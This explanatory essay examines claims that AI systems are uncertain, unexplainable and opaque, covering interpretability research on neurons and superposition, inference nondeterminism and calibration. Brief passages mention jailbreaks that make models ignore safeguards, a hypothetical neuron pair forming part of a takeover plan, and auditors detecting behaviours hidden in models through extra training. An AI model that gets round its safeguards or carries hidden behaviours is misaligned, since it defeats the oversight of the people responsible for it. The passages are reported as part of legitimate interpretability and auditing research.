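# Are AI systems uncertain, unexplainable and opaque? The transparency critique and the responses to it

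## The claim made at Bletchley Park and what its three words mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means the availability of information about a system: its data, design, testing by its makers, uses and internal workings. Many of the most capable AI systems fall short of this. Engineers set up a program that adjusts itself to very large amounts of data, rather than writing out rules for its behaviour. The result is often a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose process for getting from one to the other is hidden or not understood. This is called opacity. It worries people because banks, hospitals, courts and armies act on the outputs of such systems, and errors are hard to rule out when no one can follow the process. Researchers have proposed technical remedies, such as methods that measure a system's confidence or trace its computation. Others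 put more faith in published documentation, outside audits and disclosure laws.

Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. At the opening plenary, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told delegates that AI technology is "uncertain, unexplainable and lacks transparency". He added, "It brings risks and challenges in ethics, safety, privacy and fairness." Chan and Lawless (2023) reported both remarks for the Associated Press in *Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’ risks of artificial intelligence*.

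These are a translator's words. Coulter, Sandle and James, who covered the speech for Reuters, credited their quotations to an official translation. *Global leaders warn AI could cause 'catastrophic' harm*, by Satariano and Specia, gives the three-part remark in the same English as the Associated Press, so the reporters probably shared a source. However, the Associated Press has Wu calling for "global collaboration" where Reuters has "global cooperation". *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, Gale and Xing's (2023) report for the state-run China Daily, omits the remark. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on the exact adjectives, especially "uncertain", since the English word can mean that an outcome is random, that nobody can predict it, or that a speaker lacks confidence.

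"Uncertain" most likely means "hard to predict", because the policy Wu had come to present, the Global AI Governance Initiative, pairs explainability with predictability. Xi Jinping had announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October, two weeks before the summit, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. The official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls on developers to improve the "explainability and predictability" of AI, make data more accurate, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Wu repeated other parts of it almost word for word, including its calls for a testing system graded by risk and for lasting human control, judging by the quotations in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). China has since written its own rules and frameworks on the subject,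 but concern has persisted. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* includes an analysis of Xi's 2026 speech at the conference that finds a possible sign of growing concern about unpredictable behaviour.

Wu also saw promise in the technology. In June 2023 he had suggested to a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would usher in a "new industrial revolution", according to the introduction to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. He did not always use the three words when he discussed the dangers of large models. At a Beijing forum in March 2024 he spoke of cheaply made falsehoods, leaks of private data, emotional dependence on AI products and systems that might surpass people in some fields, but the three words do not appear in the organisers' account, China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会*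 (2024).

Wu's remedy at Bletchley was for countries to share knowledge and release AI to the public on open-source terms. The proposal was partly diplomatic. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quoted Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who pointed out that China benefits from open release. Drexel also took Wu's insistence on every nation's right to develop AI as an allusion to American limits on chip exports. Chan and Lawless also reported a more practical objection from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that anybody can adapt an open system for malicious purposes. Neither point affects whether Wu described the technology correctly.

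Dario Amodei made much the same claim two years later, though his interests were very different as head of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that the outsiders are right to be. He contrasted these systems with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake after getting most things right. Amodei repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are grown more than built. Developers set the conditions, much as a gardener supplies water, light and a trellis, and the detailed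 structure emerges from the process.

Amodei traced many problems to this ignorance. Developers cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour that they never intended. They find "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, only by trying them out. They cannot use models at all for some tasks, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. Amodei wanted interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to become good enough to work like an MRI scan for models, and he was ready to bet strongly that it would within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

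He also wanted tight export controls on chips to China, partly to allow more time for that research. Wu and Amodei agree on the diagnosis but disagree about nearly everything that should follow from it, which makes the diagnosis more credible than either man's word alone. Amodei has a commercial stake, and says openly that Anthropic hopes to sell explanation as an advantage, but a chief executive seems unlikely to invent an admission that his company doesn't know how its product works.

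### What a language model consists of

Amodei wrote that anyone who looks inside one of these systems sees vast matrices of billions of numbers. It takes a little arithmetic to see what they do.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

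The probabilities come out of a neural network, which in spite of its name is a long calculation. The network turns the tokens into lists of numbers and sends these through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the ones before. A typical unit in a layer, a "neuron", multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function:

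$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ are the incoming numbers, the $w$ are the weights, $b$ is the constant and $a$ is the neuron's activation. One common choice of $f$ leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 1 and 2, with weights 0.5 and −0.25 and a constant of 0.3. The sum and the activation are both 0.3. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −0.2 and the activation is zero. Language models also use weights in a mechanism that lets the calculation at one token draw on earlier tokens. The weights normally stay the same while people use the model, but the activations change with every input.

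No one picks the weights by hand. They start out as random numbers, and training changes them. The training software feeds the network a piece of text and checks how much probability $p$ the network gave to the token that really came next. It then computes a penalty, or loss:

$$L = -\ln p$$

If the right token had a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is only about 0.11. For each weight the software works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and it shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

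$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The size of the step depends on $\eta$, a small number that the developers choose. They repeat the step over an enormous amount of text, and further rounds of training then favour answers that people or other programs rate highly.

The developers know the training procedure exactly, because they wrote it, and they can read every weight. But the weights are not labeled with what they do, and most single neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei and his colleagues attribute this mixing to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

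### Three claims in one sentence

Wu combined three complaints, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that outputs are uncertain, meaning people cannot tell beforehand what an AI system will produce or whether it will be right. The second is that nobody can give the reasons for an output. The third is that information about the system is missing.

A roulette wheel is uncertain, but its workings are visible and easy to explain. A neural network that sorts photographs may give the same output every time for the same picture and do very well in tests, yet no one can say what in the picture determined the result. Missing information is a separate problem. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites an analysis by the computer scientist Cynthia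 Rudin, who classed COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary. The program's documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand. Anyone can obtain all the weights of a downloadable language model, but having them does not make the reasons for its answers any clearer. Wu's call for open source would therefore address the problem with COMPAS much better than the problem with the language model.

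The claims affect one another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical security service whose object-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and lets the person go. Nobody knows which patterns the system learned in training, so the guard could not have predicted the mistake. Here, the lack of an explanation makes the system unpredictable. An autonomous weapon might make the same error with no guard to check it.

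Taken literally, Wu's sentence is too broad, because the charge properly applies only to large trained networks. Wood and Rebera leave symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules, out of their argument because it is generally transparent, and they allow that small trained models may be transparent too. "Unexplainable" is also a stronger word than "unexplained", and their distinction between two degrees of opacity helps clarify the difference. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it but has too many weights and connections to work through, or when a new version replaces the model before anyone finishes reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human can understand it, for example because its layers have no meaning that people can identify, or because the system rewrites its own program as it runs.

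Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every system trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways. The practical opacity is hard to dispute, but their case for the other kind looks weaker, because one of their grounds is that the relevant mathematics or natural laws may not yet be known, and these could still be discovered. Amodei is betting that the opacity will be overcome. "Unexplained" would therefore have been a safer word at Bletchley than "unexplainable".

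### Where opacity comes from and what might cure it

"Lacks transparency" is the vaguest of the three complaints, and two scholars have done much to make it more precise. In *How the machine ‘thinks’* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about systems that classify and rank people and messages, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. She found three sources of opacity: companies and states keep some workings secret, most people lack the technical training to read the rest, and some algorithms are so large and complex that even an expert with full access cannot understand them. The third source is older than language models. Doboszewski and Elder trace the philosophers' term for it to Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 about computer simulations with more steps than a person can inspect.

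In a passage that the website DataEthics reproduces, Burrell recommended addressing these problems with a mix of regulation or audits, more transparent alternatives such as open source, public education, and greater awareness among those who write the code. She thought the right mix depends on what the system is used for.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person might want to understand. The first concerns the algorithm, meaning the method as a whole. The second concerns how programmers implemented it in code, where a mistake can make the program depart from the method. The third concerns a particular run, on particular hardware and with particular data. Scientists need transparency to explain results and to catch artefacts, which are false results that the computation itself produces, and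 Creel wants them to aim for the kind that suits the task.

With a language model, the algorithm is the hard part to understand. The people who wrote the training algorithm understand it, but nobody wrote down the method that the finished weights carry out. The run also matters, because the same model can answer differently when a company puts hidden instructions in front of the user's question or changes how the program picks its tokens.

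| What people cannot see or follow | Whose distinction | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that a company or state withholds | Burrell | Published documentation, duties to disclose, access for auditors |
| Workings that a user lacks the training to follow | Burrell | Education, explanations in plain words |
| Workings too large and complex for anyone | Burrell | Simpler models, explanations of single decisions, tracing of the internal computation |
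| The algorithm as a whole | Creel | Research into what the trained network computes |
| The code | Creel | Code review, release of the source code |
| A particular run | Creel | Records of the model version, settings, inputs and hardware |

Fixing the wrong problem can look like progress. If a company publishes all its model's weights, it ends one kind of secrecy, but the model is still just as complex. If it gives every customer a simple explanation, that may help people without technical training, but the explanation could be wrong, and only someone with deeper access could find that out.

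Much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up knowledge of how somebody built a model with knowledge of why the model gave a certain answer. Doboszewski and Elder mention a pair of terms from the researcher Anders Søgaard that fits this difference fairly well. Training-opacity is ignorance of why the weights took the values they did, given the training data. Inference-opacity is ignorance of why the network turns a given input into a given output. A developer may have the data, the code and every weight, and may even replay the whole calculation behind an answer. The replay is a complete record of billions of multiplications, but it contains no reason anyone could use. If a bank turned down a mortgage application on the advice of such a system, it could send the applicant the training code and all the weights, and she would still not know whether the problem was her income, her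 address or a typing error in the form.

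## Why a trained neural network is hard to read

A mortgage applicant who has the bank's code and weights still has no reason for her refusal, because the training process doesn't produce a record of reasons. Suppose that partway through training, the software lowers a weight from 0.5000 to 0.4997. An engineer could correctly explain that the change reduced the loss on the current batch of text, but the same explanation applies to every other weight at every other step. The weight may end up helping the network to tell a river bank from a savings bank, or to mark down people with short credit histories, but it would have acquired that role through a very long series of small corrections, with no record of what any of them was for.

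Even a specialist can do little with a list of weights, but AI models have begun to read some of them. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a small model's weights that it was trained to play Pong. Astra also repaired a known bug in a small language model by changing its weights, which raised the model's score on a popular mathematics test sixfold. The weights therefore do contain information about what a model is for. But these models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times, in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, that Astra probably gained this ability from training on earlier experiments by people. Recognising that a model plays Pong is also much easier than explaining why a large model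 gave one answer and not another.

### Not knowing how the network learned

Every step of training is simple, yet researchers do not fully understand the process as a whole. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished network encodes. Learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity because it covers everything puzzling about how the weights develop, not only how the data led to their final values. One such puzzle is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, and then, after much more training, fairly suddenly starts getting the new ones right.

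Stein and Raidl take their explanation from the study of complex systems in nature. They treat the weights as the state of a system, the update rule as the law that changes that state, and the training data as the system's environment. Training then shares three properties that make natural systems hard to follow: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each step feeds back into the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the data.

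A network with a single weight is enough to show the first two. Let it multiply its input by $w$ and then multiply the result by $w$ again, and let the task be to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1 the output is $w^2$. If the loss is the squared error, the loss and the training step are

$$L = (w^2 - 1)^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot 4w(w^2 - 1)$$

Both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ solve the task perfectly. Training that starts from 0.01 ends at 1, and training that starts from −0.01 ends at −1. The size of each step also depends on the weight that earlier steps produced. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step moves the weight only from 0.01 to 0.014. The steps then get longer as the weight grows, and shorter as it approaches 1. This is easy to follow with one weight, but in a language model, billions of weights change together, each correction depends on all the others, and a different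 batch of text would have moved them to different values.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these properties would be a different kind of learning. Their argument is strongest for forecasting, because nobody can say before a training run which weights it will end with. It is weaker as an argument against understanding a network that already exists. Doctors know a lot about how the heart works, though they can't retrace its evolution. Stein and Raidl do expect progress in understanding learning to help explain the finished network too, since learning produces it.

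### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious way to read a trained network is one neuron at a time. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, collects those that activate a neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes how convenient an ideal image classifier would be, with one neuron that fires only for the colour red, another for left-facing curves and another for dog snouts. Elhage and colleagues found some neurons like this, but they seemed rare in large language models.

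Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two cases from ResNet50, a network that classifies images. One neuron fired strongly for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The most famous case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014, which responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons can make a model harder to audit. If a neuron in a bank's model responded to both missed payments and Welsh place names, an auditor who saw it fire during a loan decision could not tell whether the model had done something reasonable or something illegal.

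A trained network is hard to read partly because nothing forces it to give each concept its own neuron. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent two concepts. It could use the activations (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, but (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) would work equally well, because the next layer could tell them apart with suitable weights. With the second pair, both neurons respond to both concepts, although no information is lost. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* calls this a basic consequence of linear algebra. The function that each neuron applies to its sum pushes networks some way towards one concept per neuron, because it acts on each neuron separately, but some neurons remain polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts.

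Under superposition, the stronger hypothesis and the one Amodei and his colleagues favour, a network fits in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. When the features were rarely active, the networks kept more of them than the layer had dimensions.

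Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how that can work, and what it costs. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of two directions, which comes from multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up, measures how much they overlap. Perpendicular directions would give 0. Here every pair gives −0.5. If the features are present with strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the layer holds the sum $h = x_1v_1 + x_2v_2 + x_3v_3$. To read off the first feature, a later part of the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $v_1$:

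$$v_1 \cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$$

The last two terms are interference from the other features.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Reading for feature 1 | Reading for feature 2 | Reading for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes all the error from the readings. When two are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were present.

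This arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. When at least one is present, a second is present in only about one case in a hundred, so the network can represent a third feature with very little interference. If each were present half the time, two or more would occur together in 57% of such cases, and the arrangement would be useless. Most things that text can be about appear in few sentences, so the idea seemed to suit language models well.

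Concepts interfere with each other more when more of them share the same neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account from 2023, puts five concepts on two neurons, so that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. Each concept then weakly activates its neighbours even when it is the only one present, and the network needs a threshold to suppress them. Larger layers have much less interference, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than dimensions while keeping nearly all of them close to perpendicular.

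The network is hard to read because no feature has a neuron to itself. In the example with three features, all three change the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3. If real networks work like this, studying single neurons will not reveal the features, and researchers first have to separate the directions. Many therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to do this.

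### The argument that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata did as much as almost anyone to spread this picture. He and Chris Olah found the circuit (a group of connected neurons) that a 2020 paper, *Zoom In*, presented as the original example of superposition. In October 2026 he reversed his position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as a working hypothesis. He argues that he and others misread the evidence, and that most neurons make sense to anyone who looks at them properly. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that was worth $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Goodfire has an obvious interest in the conclusion, though Cammarata's reputation rested partly on the view he was giving up.

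He began with the cat and car neuron. He spent a few seconds asking what single thing a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times might show, and saw a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen from an angle. Anyone can find some resemblance between two things after the fact, so it matters that the new description also fits the neuron's response to other images. The neuron fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Round shapes push its activation down, which together with those responses is good evidence for the V. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature, as HeadTopics reported in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

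The circuit in *Zoom In* seemed to show a car feature spreading into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, as the superposition hypothesis requires. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit with the structure the hypothesis requires.

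Cammarata also had to explain why he could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He blames the network's design, along with weak tools that made the layer look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition would suggest that a smaller network, with fewer neurons available, should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata found instead that the smaller networks had broader neurons. One neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is probably his best evidence, but it comes from image networks, and the worry about opacity today is mostly about language models.

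Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture in language models to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron started with the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron looks arbitrary if it is seen only at the end of training, but Cammarata could make sense of it because he watched it develop. Stein and Raidl hoped that the study of learning would provide this kind of help. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought this was an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that they were "pr" words too.

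The "diy" neuron is a weaker case than the V neuron, however. All the images for the V neuron share one property, the V. "Diy" and "do it yourself" share a history, but somebody who sees the neuron fire still has to find out which of them activated it.

### Why the percentages are not like for like

Much of the excitement came from the numbers.

| Share of neurons | Network | What counted as success |
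|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | A short description captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, a random sample of 500 | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits | A "pole" of the neuron has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first figure comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The researchers had a model predict from the description alone how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and compared the predictions with the real activations. Only 5,203 neurons passed. A neuron with a clear main function could easily fail this test, because its description might be clumsy, or might predict the strong activations well but not the many weak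 ones.

The newer figures depend on a judgement about whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. Hindustan Times gives a figure of 70% for GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata reached with the help of modern AI tools. Chance in the choice of 500 neurons could shift that figure by only about four percentage points either way, and the change of standard matters far more. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, Cammarata also changed the unit he counts. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each side, or pole, separately, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs on opposite sides can count as two clean poles. He classes about another 7% of the poles as having two related jobs and says he does not yet understand the last 2–4%.

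Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers are imprecise. The share depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron in his essay fires strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Some of its firings that seemed unrelated turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata included a rough score because early readers felt lost without one, but he would prefer that people not rely on it.

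Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the essay and the reactions to it and concluded that there had been no "apples-to-apples" jump from 1.7% to 90%. He thought the work was solid and important but overstated in places, and said it did not mean interpretability would soon be solved. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon was far more excited and thought it might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, congratulated Cammarata, but acknowledged in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows. Interpretability researchers seem to have been less enthusiastic. Evžen Wybitul summed up the view of Leo Gao and other specialists as "it's... fine" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

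Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reported. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, and the "diy" neuron seems to support his objection.

Goodfire has since published stricter tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using AI agents that ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom about the right subject. In a harder one, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions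 worse, and then put in activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. It worked for strong activations, which account for most of the neurons' effect in the model. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, also found that most neurons have either a single role or one that heavily outweighs the rest, though they say some are genuinely polysemantic.

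Even before the essay, there were signs that neurons deserved another look. In January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues had found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons could describe a model's computation with as few parts as the features from sparse autoencoders. The critics have not overturned the narrower claim that neurons are much more readable than most of the field believed in 2023.

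### What the neurons do together

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear main function. He told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. An inspector who knew the usual meaning of both neurons would see nothing worrying in either. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most of these pairs surely do nothing interesting, but the inspector cannot know beforehand which ones matter.

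*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. A catalogue of neurons would be easier to compile, since the neurons are already there, but that wouldn't make it a complete description.

Cammarata thinks the size of networks will help. He compares the task to a crossword, in which each answer narrows down the ones that cross it, and argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than pulling out one vague concept such as deception. Larger models also have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. The last step of his argument, which he labels "highly speculative", is that studying neurons and their connections directly might be most of what interpretability needs. He has arguably made a start on understanding a whole network, but Nanda wants to know how anyone will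 tell when that work is finished.

Researchers can measure how many neurons somebody would have to follow at once. Tigges and colleagues found that only a small share matter at any moment in a "mixture of experts" model, which divides many of its neurons into groups and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few groups. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups to zero, the loss rose by just 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs 37.9% of its neurons for each token, or about 14,000. The largest has 36 times as many neurons and needs 21.5% of them, or about 286,000. A reader of the largest model would have clearer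 neurons, but would have to follow about twenty times as many for each token.

inneratom-ai also raised a doubt about the neurons that Goodfire measured. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the sorting of tokens into groups. A neuron that only ever receives a narrow selection of tokens will naturally look specialised. inneratom-ai has not yet tested this on Goodfire's model, which sorts its tokens differently. A test of the 90% figure itself is still to come.

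Another follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), shows that neurons can work together in ways that people can follow. Shone and Dunlap, who did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that the layers pass along. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It added "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only when its output is ignored. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

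They also switched off neurons to find where a model stores facts. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a fact is usually not stored in a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts that a person could interpret. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because the meanings of the individual neurons help explain what the group does. It doesn't address the case that worries him most, in which the individual meanings give no hint of what the group does.

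Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied readable neurons to practical problems. Neurons selected by meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readable neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in models through extra training, and helped explain what happens when developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to leave the knowledge in the weights and only stop the model from using it.

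## How AI outputs are uncertain and how the uncertainty is measured

Researchers can learn a lot about a model's uncertainty from its outputs alone, without examining its neurons. How much they can learn depends on what "uncertain" means. It can mean that a model gives different answers to the same question, that it makes mistakes without any sign of them, or that it behaves differently in conditions unlike those of its training and tests. It can also mean that nobody may know what a new model can do until developers have built and tested it. Wu's word "uncertain" covers all four problems, but solving one often does nothing for the others.

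### Different answers to the same question

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model first computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature $T$ is a setting that controls how much the draw favours the most probable token. Suppose the text so far is "Richard Feynman liked to play the" and only three tokens can come next.

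| Token | Score | Probability at $T = 0.5$ | At $T = 1$ | At $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bongos | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| drums | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| piano | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

An operator can repeat a random draw exactly by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Customers don't always have such control. Anthropic tells programmers who use Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out the temperature setting, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

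At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score instead. Even then, the same prompt can produce different answers. Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, as they reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

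The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. He's team pointed out that the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time, although engineers had often blamed the variation on a chip's many processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The order of addition changes because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the chip's programs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and all the later text then builds on a different word.

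Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the programs so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers on another project, SGLang, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. On a busy server, a single request needing repeatable output can cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, according to *LLM-42* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that controls the size of the calculations and leaves the fast programs unchanged. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the rewritten programs. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduling and memory systems around the model must also be repeatable, or they will feed it different inputs.

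A company can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower or more expensive computing. A bank's auditor could then rerun a refused mortgage application and get the same refusal. This wouldn't show whether the refusal was right, since a system can repeat a false answer every time.

### Wrong answers and stated confidence

No one expects a model to be right every time, but it would be much safer if its confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between the two. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bands by confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and weight the gaps by the number of answers $n_b$ in the band:

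$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.10.

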